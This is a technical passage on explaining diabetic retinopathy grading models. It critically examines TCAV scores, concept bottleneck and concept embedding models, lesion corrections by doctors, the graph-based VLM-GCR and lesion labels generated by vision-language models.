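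The photographs with IRMA at grade 2 may be graded correctly. Storås and Sundgaard's summary of the 2003 scale lists "prominent" IRMA as the criterion for severe disease, so a grader could reasonably leave an eye with faint IRMA at grade 2. A label that records only "present" or "absent" would not distinguish that eye from one with extensive IRMA. The ranking may also be unstable. With 50 photographs, each one that changes sign moves the score by 0.02, so a few such changes could reverse the order of two lesions with similar scores.

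The test for new vessels has a design weakness, although its result looks like the clearest success. New vessels make an eye proliferative by definition, so the positive photographs should nearly all be grade 4, while most of the negative ones are probably lower grades. The researchers balanced the other lesions but do not mention balancing the grades. A classifier could therefore separate the two sets using whatever the network has learned about grade 4 in general, including laser scars or bleeding, and the resulting direction would raise the grade 4 score. A better test would use only proliferative eyes without new vessels as negatives. FGADR has enough photographs with those labels, although some of the labels may be wrong.

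Six lesions and four grades make 24 tests. If none of the effects were real, about one test would still be expected to pass at the 5% level, and Storås and Sundgaard do not report correcting for this. They conclude that the explanations agree with medical knowledge. They also conclude that TCAV offers the best balance of accuracy and explainability for DR grading, because the bottleneck models they built for comparison graded less accurately on the combined test set. They had not yet asked ophthalmologists whether the scores were useful.

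### Applying a class-wide score to one patient

If a network grades a patient's eye as proliferative and the TCAV score for new vessels at grade 4 is 0.8, the clinician cannot conclude that the network found new vessels in this eye. The TCAV score summarises 50 other photographs, and in ten of them a step towards new vessels did not raise the grade 4 score. The TCAV score does not show whether the patient's eye resembles those ten or the other 40.

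The TCAV score also does not depend on the lesion being present. Sensitivity measures how the network's output would change if its internal representation moved towards new vessels, and it can be positive in an eye that has none. A network could have a TCAV score of 1 for new vessels on a set of eyes that were all graded proliferative because of bleeding in front of the retina.

Storås and Sundgaard also calculated the score from test photographs grouped by reference grade, whereas a clinician knows only the grade that the network gave. With a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, the network would grade roughly 94 of 250 such photographs incorrectly. The score for grade 4 therefore includes proliferative eyes that the network graded lower, and leaves out eyes that it wrongly graded as proliferative.

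The 0.44 in the example above is a sensitivity for the patient's photograph. It describes the effect of a small hypothetical change, not how much the existing lesions contributed to the grade. Wenkmann and Garreau list two extensions for individual images, CAVLI and Visual-TCAV. Visual-TCAV adds a map that locates the concept in the picture.

A class-wide score is more useful to someone who has to decide whether to trust the network in general. If hard exudates, or an irrelevant feature such as the brand of camera, scored near 1 for grade 1 in every run, the hospital would have good reason to investigate before using the model. A score near 0.5 for an important lesion is harder to interpret, because the network may ignore the lesion or the example photographs may have produced a poor CAV. The CAV's accuracy on held-out photographs would help distinguish these cases, but Storås and Sundgaard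 do not report it for the lesions they studied.

### Later work on retinal models

In *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) pasted lesions into 50 healthy fundus photographs, keeping everything else in the eye the same. They then compared a small network's internal outputs before and after the change. The network separated healthy eyes from eyes with advanced disease. A measure of the direction of its outputs, based on cosine similarity, fell from 0.864 to 0.831 with one cotton wool spot, to 0.808 with one bleed and to 0.759 with several bleeds.

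This design avoids the problem of lesions that occur together and gives a result for each photograph, but a pasted patch can have edges and colours that no real lesion has, and the network may respond to those. Pasting in a meaningless patch of the same size would show how much of the shift in the network's internal outputs comes from the pasting itself. Even when these outputs shift, the diagnosis may not change.

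The model in *PSScreen V2* (2025) screens photographs for several eye diseases. Its developers checked it with the original form of TCAV, testing one concept per disease: microaneurysms for DR, scars for age-related macular degeneration and patchy atrophy for pathologic myopia. They fitted the CAVs on validation photographs from public datasets, calculated the scores on test photographs, and concluded that the model uses clinically meaningful features.

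That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The developers used only one concept per disease, so they had no irrelevant concept to compare it with, and they describe no test against control sets. Microaneurysms occur in most eyes with DR, so a direction that separates eyes with microaneurysms from eyes without them may largely separate diseased eyes from healthy ones. Almost any accurate DR detector would be sensitive to such a direction. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, included a finding that should score low at grade 4.

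Some recent retinal work gets its concepts from vision-language models instead of sets of labelled examples. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), for instance, uses Qwen2.5-VL to obtain responses for concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The paper warns that such concepts can sound clinically plausible but be unreliable, for example by changing between repeated runs, and the system is designed to audit explanations that use them.

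*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of models for tissue images, describes TCAV as still mostly a research tool and stresses that its results depend strongly on the quality, number and variety of the example images. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey that recounts the DR experiment of Kim and colleagues, suggests that medical imaging has made little use of concept explanations because users have to supply those examples. For new vessels, for instance, a positive set of 45 photographs leaves only four others in FGADR with this lesion for checking the CAV.

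## Concept bottleneck models that grade through lesions

TCAV leaves the grader it tests unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a grader designed to base its grade on lesions. The first part of the model predicts from the photograph which lesions are present, and the second part calculates the grade from those predictions alone. If the model misses new vessels, a doctor can correct that prediction and the model recalculates the grade.

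In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Storås and Sundgaard later built two such models for DR, alongside the ordinary classifier they tested with TCAV.

### From photograph to lesions to grade

Let *x* be the photograph, *g* the part that predicts lesions and *f* the part that predicts the grade. Then

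*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

where *ĉ* is a list with one number per lesion and *ŷ* is the predicted grade. With six lesions, *f* has only six numbers to work with, whereas the last layer of the ordinary grader has 1,024. This narrowing is the bottleneck.

To build one, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an ordinary image network so that it has exactly one output per concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, the output is a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit. It converts to a probability as follows:

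*p*ⱼ = 1 / [1 + exp(−*ĉ*ⱼ)]

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a logit of 4.6 to 99%. During training, a loss penalises outputs that disagree with the lesion label *T*ⱼ, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent:

*L*ⱼ = −[*T*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ + (1 − *T*ⱼ) log(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

If a photograph has haemorrhages and the network gives them a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, but if it gives them 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The grade has a similar loss, *L*_grade = −log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability the network gives to the correct grade, *k*. Lesion labels are needed only for training, and the finished model grades from the photograph alone.

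The grading part can be as simple as logistic regression, which Storås and Sundgaard used. It scores each grade as a weighted sum of the six lesion outputs plus a constant. Five grades require 35 numbers, few enough for a person to read. The lesion part is still a deep network, however, and nothing in the model shows why it predicted a haemorrhage.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

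Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, *g* learns to predict lesions from photographs, while *f* learns to predict grades from the true lesion labels. The parts are connected only when the model is used, so *f* then receives *g*'s predictions instead of the true labels it was trained on.

In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to *g*'s mistakes. For example, if *g* misses half of all new vessels, *f* can learn that a low score for new vessels is only weak evidence against proliferative disease.

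In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

*L*_grade + λ(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*₆)

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the lesions relative to predicting the grade. With a very small λ, the model is close to an ordinary classifier, and its "haemorrhage" output can come to encode whatever helps predict the grade. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

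The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays. The task was to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The root mean square error was 0.42 to 0.44 for the three bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the birds, where the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly to assign the arthritis grade, which probably helps explain the better result on the x-rays.

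### Correcting a lesion at test time

Test-time intervention means replacing a predicted concept with a corrected value and recalculating the result, without changing the model's weights. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by using the concept labels as corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly higher error than the others with no corrections. Its grading part had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, however, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error, because the model's concepts no longer matched their names well.

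In sequential and joint models, the value to enter for a present/absent concept isn't obvious, because *f* has learned from logits. A doctor who sees haemorrhages might enter 1, but a logit of 1 means a probability of only 73%. Entering 0 for "absent" would be worse, since a logit of 0 means 50%. A probability of exactly 100% would require an infinite logit.

Koh and colleagues therefore took values from the training photographs. They sorted the network's logits for each concept and used the 5th percentile for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Storås and Sundgaard did the same with the 1st and 99th percentiles. They don't explain the change, but it makes sense for rare lesions. Fewer than 3% of FGADR photographs have new vessels marked, so if the network ranked every photograph perfectly, the 95th percentile would fall on a photograph without new vessels and the 99th on one with them.

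Suppose the logit for new vessels is −4 and the 99th percentile is 1, so the correction raises the logit by 5. If the weight for new vessels is 0.1 in the grade 3 score and 0.8 in the grade 4 score, the correction adds 0.5 to the first score and 4 to the second. An eye that scored 2 for grade 3 and 0.5 for grade 4 now scores 2.5 and 4.5, so the predicted grade changes from severe to proliferative. Storås and Sundgaard show a real case of this kind, in which the model had graded a proliferative eye as severe because it missed the new vessels.

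Koh and colleagues call their choice of percentiles ad hoc. When they gave *f* probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error on bird images without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Another option is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it to *f*, so that a correction changes one digit to the other. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), rounding also prevents leakage, where a concept score carries extra information about the diagnosis, but it lowers accuracy.

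### Two bottleneck models for retinopathy

Storås and Sundgaard trained their models sequentially. They started the lesion network, a Densenet-121, from the weights of their ordinary grader and trained it further to predict all six common lesions. They then fitted the logistic regression to its predictions. They trained on FGADR because only it has both grades and labels for all six lesions.

They also trained a model on the four most common lesions, leaving out IRMA and new vessels. This let them add photographs from DDR, IDRiD and DIARETDB1. To discourage the models from always predicting the common lesions, they included photographs of healthy eyes, but they don't report how many.

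On FGADR test photographs, the six-concept model got 86.2% of its lesion predictions right and the four-concept model 82.5%. But the six-concept average also includes IRMA and new vessels, which are rare enough that always predicting "absent" would be right about 91% and 97% of the time, respectively. If the six-concept model only matched those rates, its average for the four common lesions would be about 82.1%, slightly below the four-concept model's. This would fit Storås and Sundgaard's remark that the four-concept model was better at the four lesions it covered.

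The table gives the grading results. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the predicted grades match the reference grades. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

| Test photographs | Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Ordinary classifier | 81.2% | 62.3% | 0.615 |
| Combined | Four concepts | 71.9% | 44.8% | 0.416 |
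| Combined | Six concepts | 24.8% | 39.9% | 0.095 |
| FGADR only | Ordinary classifier | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.547 |
| FGADR only | Four concepts | 52.9% | 51.7% | 0.384 |
| FGADR only | Six concepts | 55.0% | 56.0% | 0.416 |

On FGADR, the six-concept model beat the ordinary classifier by only 0.8 points on balanced accuracy and trailed it by almost 12 points on plain accuracy. Storås and Sundgaard write that the six-concept model performed best on this dataset, which is true only of balanced accuracy. A tenth of FGADR contains about ten healthy eyes, and each grade counts for a fifth of balanced accuracy, so grading one of those eyes differently would change the score by about 2 points, more than the model's lead.

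Leaving out IRMA and new vessels seems to have hurt the grading. The four-concept model had more training data, yet its balanced accuracy on FGADR was about 4 points lower than the six-concept model's. Storås and Sundgaard attribute this to the missing lesions, which is plausible because new vessels define proliferative disease. But with so few test photographs, the difference is only suggestive.

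### Why accuracy fell to 24.8%

The six-concept model's accuracy of 24.8% is far below the roughly 68% that always answering "none" would achieve on the combined photographs. If the test set has the same mix of grades as the full collections, the model must have graded most healthy eyes as diseased. Even if all its correct answers were for healthy eyes, it would have recognised only about 37% of them.

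A likely reason is the training data. Only 101 of FGADR's 1,842 photographs (5.5%) are grade 0, and over three quarters have microaneurysms and haemorrhages. A lesion network trained on them has few examples of healthy retinas and can do fairly well by predicting the common lesions in almost every photograph. FGADR is also small, with about 1,470 photographs in its training portion, while the ordinary classifier learned from more than 33,800 photographs taken with many devices. In their 2023 slides, Storås and Sundgaard say that the poor generalisation is probably due to limited training data.

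The logistic regression may have added to the problem, because its constants reflect how common each grade was in training. FGADR has about six moderate eyes for every healthy one, so a regression fitted to it would favour "moderate" by the same ratio when an eye's lesion scores are equally typical of both grades. The combined collections have four healthy eyes for every moderate one, so there the same eye is more likely to be healthy. Any reweighting of the grades during training would weaken this effect, as would the extra healthy photographs.

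Most of the combined test photographs have no lesion labels, so the results cannot show how much of the failure came from the lesion network and how much from the regression. Storås and Sundgaard could find out with fairly little extra work by keeping their lesion network and refitting the regression on all 33,800 graded photographs. In sequential training, the regression learns from predicted lesions, so it needs only the grades as labels. If accuracy recovered, the regression was the main problem, whereas if it stayed low, the lesion predictions were failing on photographs from other sources.

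Bottleneck models can handle new kinds of image better than ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues trained models on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then switched the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Each concept, such as a black wing, had appeared on many backgrounds in training, so the bottleneck models couldn't easily link it to any one of them. By contrast, nearly all the FGADR photographs show diseased eyes.

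### What the corrections achieved

Storås and Sundgaard tested corrections only on FGADR, where they had labels for all six lesions. They replaced lesion predictions that disagreed with the labels, starting with the lesion whose correction alone most improved balanced accuracy and continuing in descending order of improvement.

When they did this for every test photograph, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%, a loss of about two photographs out of roughly 184. The two measures can move in opposite directions because balanced accuracy gives more weight to each photograph of a rare grade. For instance, grading two more of ten healthy eyes correctly and four more of 65 severe eyes incorrectly would lower accuracy by about 1 point and raise balanced accuracy by nearly 3. The paper doesn't report which grades changed.

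When they corrected the lesion predictions only in photographs that the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy reached 69.4% and accuracy 64.6%. This requires knowing in advance which grades are wrong, and a doctor who knew that would hardly need the model. Accuracy also cannot fall, because the correctly graded photographs are left unchanged. The 59.0% is closer to what a doctor could achieve by checking the lesions in every photograph, though it still assumes that the doctor always agrees with the labels.

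The two experiments together suggest that the corrections fixed many grades but spoiled about as many others, leaving the total almost unchanged. Correcting the misgraded photographs fixed about 18 of 83. If the same 18 were fixed when every photograph was corrected, the corrections must also have spoiled about 20 grades that had been right, because the number of correct grades fell by two. This estimate is approximate because the best result on the full set came from correcting five lesions, while the best result on the misgraded photographs came from correcting all six.

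Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, propose reporting these two effects separately. For each correction they calculate the change in the model's loss. Harm *H* is the average of the increases and useful gain *G* the average of the decreases, with the other cases counted as 0, so that

loss after correction = loss before correction + *H* − *G*

They tested this on breast ultrasound, where a model predicts features such as the margin of a lump and then whether it is malignant. One training method reduced the harm from corrections compared with another, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced their benefit by more. The model had simply become less responsive to corrections. Measuring gains and losses separately in the DR results would show whether the corrections are mostly harmless or whether large gains and losses cancel out.

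Some of the damage may come from FGADR's labels. Most of its proliferative photographs have no new vessels marked. If the model predicts new vessels in one of these eyes and correctly grades it as proliferative, the correction sets new vessels to absent and removes the main reason for the right grade. The percentile values could also cause errors. A haemorrhage that the network missed is likely to be small or faint, but the correction gives it the score of the most obvious haemorrhages in the training set, which could raise the grade from moderate to severe. Storås and Sundgaard found that correcting haemorrhages brought no further improvement on the full test set, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

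Doctors would probably correct only one or two lesions, and correcting some errors but not others can make the grade less accurate. Suppose a model wrongly predicts IRMA and misses new vessels in the same proliferative eye. If the doctor removes the IRMA but overlooks the new vessels, the grade may move from severe to moderate, further from the truth. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied such partial corrections on bird photographs. They trained models to perform well once every concept was correct, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. Penalising such increases during training cut this to 51.4%. These percentages include very small increases, and the bird models, unlike the DR models, had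 an extra channel that let information bypass the concepts.

Doctors who make mistakes also gain less from correcting concepts than the simulations suggest. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which models classify cartoon robots by their body parts. A standard bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time without corrections and 92.0% with every uncertain concept corrected perfectly. With a simulated expert who was right about 80% of the concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy to 88.6%, but correcting all the uncertain ones raised it to only 86.0%. This suggests that a doctor who finds IRMA hard to recognise might do better to leave the model's prediction of it uncorrected.

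### Two eyes with the same lesions and different grades

Even with its lesion answers corrected across the whole FGADR test set, the model still misgraded about 46% of the photographs. This may be partly because the six answers do not contain enough information to determine the grade. That explanation follows from the grading scale, and Storås and Sundgaard did not test it.

Two eyes could both have microaneurysms, haemorrhages and hard exudates, but no soft exudates, IRMA, new vessels or venous beading. Eye A has three haemorrhages in total, while eye B has 25 in each of the four quadrants.

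| | Micro-aneurysms | Haemorrhages | Hard exudates | Soft exudates | IRMA | New vessels | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (moderate) |
| Eye B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (severe) |

If *f* receives only these zeros and ones, it must give both eyes the same grade, so at least one grade is wrong. A more complex *f* or more training data would not help. If 60 moderate and 40 severe eyes share these six answers, no *f* can exceed 60% accuracy on them, which it reaches by grading them all moderate. Moderate and severe eyes make up two thirds of FGADR, so this limit could matter a great deal there, but nobody has counted how many of them share the same six answers.

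The model may not have this limit before correction. Its haemorrhage output is a logit, which might be higher for eye B because there is more blood to detect. The regression could then use the score as a rough count of haemorrhages, which would be a form of leakage. This might improve the grades, but a doctor reading "haemorrhages: 99%" would think haemorrhages are almost certainly present, and wouldn't know that the score also affects the grade as a rough count. Replacing the score with a fixed percentile removes any information about the count.

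The robot experiments show that a missing concept can lower accuracy. In one version, the concept list left out some foot shapes that appeared only in the test images. After every uncertain concept was corrected, the bottleneck model correctly classified 77% of the robots with those feet and 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was still about 2 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. Three other bottleneck designs, which pass extra image information to the final prediction, did not beat the ordinary network either. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that no intervention can correct a concept that isn't in the list.

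For DR, the obvious remedy is to add concepts such as "more than 20 haemorrhages in the upper left quadrant" and "venous beading in two quadrants". Rovai and Rovai include counts of this kind among the 24 variables they use to describe an eye. *PARAGraph* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) records the area of each lesion and its position relative to the optic disc and fovea. Such details also give the doctor more to check, and confirming a count of 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant takes much longer than confirming that an eye has any.

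### Choosing between a bottleneck model and TCAV

Concept bottleneck models need far more labelled data than TCAV. TCAV needed only 90 example photographs per lesion, and the classifier it explained needed only grades. The six-concept bottleneck model needed a grade and all six lesion labels for every training photograph, which restricted it to FGADR.

A good list of concepts can reduce the data a model needs. On the knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. But the full x-ray dataset has 36,369 entries, so even a quarter of it is several times the size of FGADR.

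TCAV also lets the user choose concepts after the grader is trained. If a hospital already uses a grader and an ophthalmologist asks about venous beading, a researcher can collect examples and run the test without changing the grader. Adding venous beading to a bottleneck model requires labelling the training photographs again and retraining the model.

In return, the bottleneck model gives a doctor control over an individual result. The doctor can change "new vessels" from absent to present and see whether the grade changes. With TCAV, the doctor can choose different concepts or example photographs, but the patient's grade stays the same. Koh and colleagues point out that finding a concept's direction inside an ordinary network isn't enough to know how to change that concept alone. The directions can also be less accurate. On the knee x-rays, linear probes of an ordinary network predicted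 the concepts with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

Changing a lesion in the model shows how that lesion affects the grade. If a doctor removes IRMA from the model's predicted lesions and the grade falls from severe to moderate, then the severe grade for that image depended on IRMA. A TCAV score could not establish this because it describes a whole class, not a single prediction.

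Storås and Sundgaard's preference for TCAV is reasonable for someone choosing a grader today, since their six-concept model's 24.8% accuracy on varied photographs is too low to use. It is less convincing as a comparison of the methods. The ordinary classifier had about 23 times as many training photographs as FGADR could supply, so the difference in accuracy reflects the data as well as the bottleneck. Training an ordinary classifier on FGADR alone would help separate the two effects, but they report no such test.

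A fairer test on varied photographs would need more collections with both grades and lesion labels, including labels for IRMA and new vessels.

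## Grading models that link lesions together or learn them without lesion labels

Storås and Sundgaard's bottleneck models reduced each photograph to four or six lesion scores and needed lesion labels for every training photograph. Some later graders keep more information about each lesion and link lesions that tend to occur together. Others learn about lesions from automatic labels or from the grades alone, so ophthalmologists don't have to mark every photograph.

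### Replacing one score with a list of numbers

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the bottleneck's single number for each concept with a list of numbers, called a concept embedding. For each lesion *i*, the network calculates two lists from the photograph, one for the lesion being present (*z*ᵢ⁺) and one for it being absent (*z*ᵢ⁻). It then mixes them according to the predicted probability of the lesion, *p*ᵢ:

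*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ⁻

Suppose the "present" list for haemorrhages is (2, 1), the "absent" list is (−1, 0) and the probability is 0.9. The grading part then receives (1.7, 0.9). If a doctor rules out haemorrhages, the probability becomes 0 and the grading part receives (−1, 0).

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that such models are about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and that corrections help them more than they help plain bottleneck models. For DR, the "present" list could still reflect the number of haemorrhages after a doctor confirms that they are present, whereas a correction in a plain bottleneck model removes that information. But the doctor can't see this information in the list, and the list could also encode things other than the number of haemorrhages.

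Retinal researchers also built lesion detection into transformers, networks that learn which parts of an image to combine. *Lesion-Aware Transformers for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced one designed to grade eyes and find lesions together without lesion annotations. *Concept-based Lesion Aware Transformer for Interpretable Retinal Disease Diagnosis* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAT, which treats lesions as named concepts that a user can correct.

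### Linking lesions that occur together

Unlike plain bottleneck and concept embedding models, Xu and colleagues' VLM-GCR (vision-language model guided graph concept reasoning) explicitly represents which lesions tend to appear together. It uses the same six lesions as their MFIDDR labels, so it has no concept for IRMA or new vessels.

The method starts by counting how often each pair of lesions occurs together at each grade in the training photographs:

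*M*⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ = (grade *k* photographs with both lesions *i* and *j*) / (all grade *k* photographs)

Each grade has its own co-occurrence matrix, a table showing the share of eyes that have both lesions in a pair. If 60 of 100 moderate (grade 2) eyes have both microaneurysms and haemorrhages, the grade 2 entry for that pair is 0.6. The grade 1 entry should be 0, because the scale allows only microaneurysms at that grade.

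The grade of a new photograph is unknown, so the network provisionally estimates the probability of each grade directly from the image features. It then averages the matrices, weighting each by the probability of its grade. If the estimate is 20% moderate and 80% severe, and a pair has the values 0.6 and 0.9 at those grades, the averaged value is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84.

These averaged values become the links in a graph whose nodes are the six lesions. Each lesion starts with a list of numbers that the network has calculated from the photograph. The lesions then exchange information, a process called message passing:

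*m* = ReLU(*M S*)

Here *S* holds the current lists, one row per lesion, and *M* holds the averaged links. Each lesion's message is a weighted sum of the other lesions' lists, with negative values set to 0 by ReLU. A gated recurrent unit, a small learned component, controls how much of the message is added to the lesion's own list. After three rounds, the model predicts which lesions are present, mixes the "present" and "absent" lists as a concept embedding model does, and calculates the final grade from the result.

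The network's provisional guess at the grade influences its lesion predictions, so they are not independent evidence for the grade. Suppose a photograph has a faint pale patch and the network's first guess is "severe". Strong links between haemorrhages and soft exudates at that grade could make the network more likely to label the patch a soft exudate. The explanation would then give the soft exudate as a reason for grading the eye as severe. A doctor reading the explanation can't tell how much of that prediction came from the patch and how much from the guess.

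### What the links added

Xu and colleagues evaluated VLM-GCR using 2,334 DDR photographs, 1,045 of them healthy, and held back a fifth for testing. The table compares it with four of the eight competing models, all trained with lesion labels. The multi-task model predicts both lesions and grades but doesn't use one to explain the other. For a given grade, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random photograph with that grade higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

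| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 81.28% | 93.52% | 0.7352 |
| Plain bottleneck | 80.78% | 93.14% | 0.7417 |
| Concept embedding | 81.57% | 93.22% | 0.7521 |
| CLAT | 82.32% | 94.09% | 0.7452 |
| VLM-GCR | 83.10% | 94.74% | 0.7515 |

VLM-GCR had the highest accuracy and AUC, but the concept embedding model had a slightly higher kappa. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and both models' kappas varied by more than 0.01 between runs, so the difference in kappa is too small to show which model is better. On the larger MFIDDR test set of 8,604 photographs, VLM-GCR had the highest average on all five grading measures, though its lead in kappa was only 0.005.

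The links seem to account for some of the gain. Without the graph, grading AUC on DDR fell from 94.74% to 93.57% and lesion AUC from 93.51% to 92.17%. With a single graph for all grades, grading AUC was 94.11% and lesion AUC was 92.49%.

The plain bottleneck was only half a percentage point less accurate than the multi-task model, whereas the six-concept model of Storås and Sundgaard performed far worse than their ordinary classifier on varied photographs. The DDR set contained many healthy eyes, and the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. This supports the suspicion that FGADR's shortage of healthy eyes caused much of the concept model's poor performance in the earlier experiment.

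The model also may not directly detect every lesion it reports. Xu and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. *HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) puts the width of a microaneurysm at 2 to 3 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, which works out to about one pixel at the smaller size. The network may therefore partly infer microaneurysms from other signs of disease. The lesion AUC of 93.51% is an average over lesions, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

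### Correcting a lesion, a link or the grade

In VLM-GCR, a doctor can correct a lesion prediction and the model recalculates the grade, as in any bottleneck model. The doctor can also enter a different grade, which replaces the provisional guess and changes the links, and therefore the lesion predictions. The doctor can also edit a link directly, which affects both the lesion predictions and the grade.

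On DDR, Xu and colleagues found that grading improved as they corrected more lesion predictions, and that VLM-GCR outperformed the plain bottleneck and concept embedding models throughout. Entering the correct grade also improved the lesion predictions.

The improvement from entering the grade is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the model has the correct grade, it can use the co-occurrence matrix to predict which lesions are likely, without detecting anything new in the photograph. For example, if a doctor changes a grade from moderate to severe and the probability of soft exudates rises, the explanation agrees better with the doctor because the doctor entered the grade it is based on.

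Doctors seem unlikely to edit links in a clinic. A link describes how often two lesions occur together across many eyes, whereas a single eye either has both lesions or doesn't. An ophthalmologist might reasonably correct the matrix of links once for the whole system, but would have little basis for changing a value from 0.84 to 0.7 for one patient.

Xu and colleagues write that ophthalmologists or vision-language models could make the corrections, but report no test in which ophthalmologists did. They followed the procedure from the work on concept embeddings, so the corrections presumably came from the dataset's labels rather than from an expert. The code that Wen and colleagues released for CLAT also has a command to test the model with "automatic intervention". These experiments show how the models respond to correct answers, but not whether doctors would find the errors or have time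 to fix them.

### Getting lesion labels from other models

Xu and colleagues also trained VLM-GCR without the human lesion labels, a setting they call "concept-free". GPT-4.1 proposed the lesions and estimated how often each pair occurs together at each grade, and these estimates replaced the counts from labelled photographs. The researchers labelled the training photographs by combining written descriptions of the findings from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the output of a segmentation model, which outlines lesions. The two language models each received the photograph with a prompt based on its correct grade.

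Trained classifiers turned these outputs into lesion scores, and another component learned how much weight to give each source for each photograph. A lesion counted as present if its combined score reached 0.4. Xu and colleagues had first tried labeling lesions with a single vision-language model, but found that it tended to label findings that were not there.

The results on DDR show how much each source helped:

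| Source of the lesion labels | Grading AUC | Lesion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 94.74% | 93.51% |
| All three automatic sources | 93.17% | 89.71% |
| Without the segmentation model | 92.56% | 87.02% |
| Without Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.97% | 86.19% |
| Without GPT-4.1 | 91.09% | 84.89% |

With automatic labels, VLM-GCR graded about as well as the plain bottleneck model trained on human labels. But "concept-free" overstates how much expert labeling the method avoids, because the segmentation model had already been trained for DR lesions, which normally requires outlines drawn by experts. If its training photographs included some from DDR, the 89.71% would also be too optimistic for a hospital whose photographs the segmentation model had never seen. The 87.02% reached without the segmentation model is closer to what the method can do with no lesion labels.

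Even that figure depends on prompts that included information about the correct grade. A language model that receives the grade "severe" can list haemorrhages and soft exudates because they are typical of severe disease, whether or not it detects them. The resulting labels would often be right but would make the lesions fit the grades better than they do in real eyes. Xu and colleagues could measure this by giving the language models the grade without the photograph. If lesion AUC stayed close to 87%, the descriptions would add little beyond the grade.

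*HierarchiRetina* gives some idea of how well segmentation models can label lesions by themselves. Uddin and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four lesion types and compared its outlines with experts' outlines using Dice, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The scores were 0.579 for hard exudates, 0.510 for haemorrhages, 0.408 for cotton wool spots and only 0.184 for microaneurysms. A present/absent label does not require exact outlines, and each model found its lesion in at least 97% of the test photographs. But all of those photographs contained the lesion, so the test did not measure how often the models would mark one in an eye without it.

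*Weakly Supervised Patch Annotation for Improved Screening of Diabetic Retinopathy* points out that experts' coarse outlines include healthy retina and their partial ones leave lesions out, so a model trained on them learns from wrong examples. It proposes labelling small patches of the photograph automatically instead. *Interpretable Few-Shot Retinal Disease Diagnosis with Concept-Guided Prompting of Vision-Language Models* uses GPT models to supply the concepts, which addresses how to choose them but not how to find them in a photograph.

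### Tests of newer vision-language models

Newer models have superseded GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they might label lesions better. Two recent benchmarks bear on this, though only indirectly.

*EyeVQA* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 20,000 questions about eye images without training them for the task. The correct answers came from existing expert annotations, including diagnoses, grades and lesion outlines. The best model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, scored 62.8 out of 100 overall and 63.2 on DR. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 55.7 on DR and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 55.2. These scores combine several kinds of question, some of which require comparing four images, so they don't measure how often a model labels lesions correctly.

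Models that recognised disease well were not always good at locating it. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, came second on DR with 62.5 but scored 6.2 for drawing boxes around findings across the whole benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the best score for boxes, 58.1. A model that gives the right diagnosis may therefore be unable to locate the evidence, which matters if its answers are used as lesion labels.

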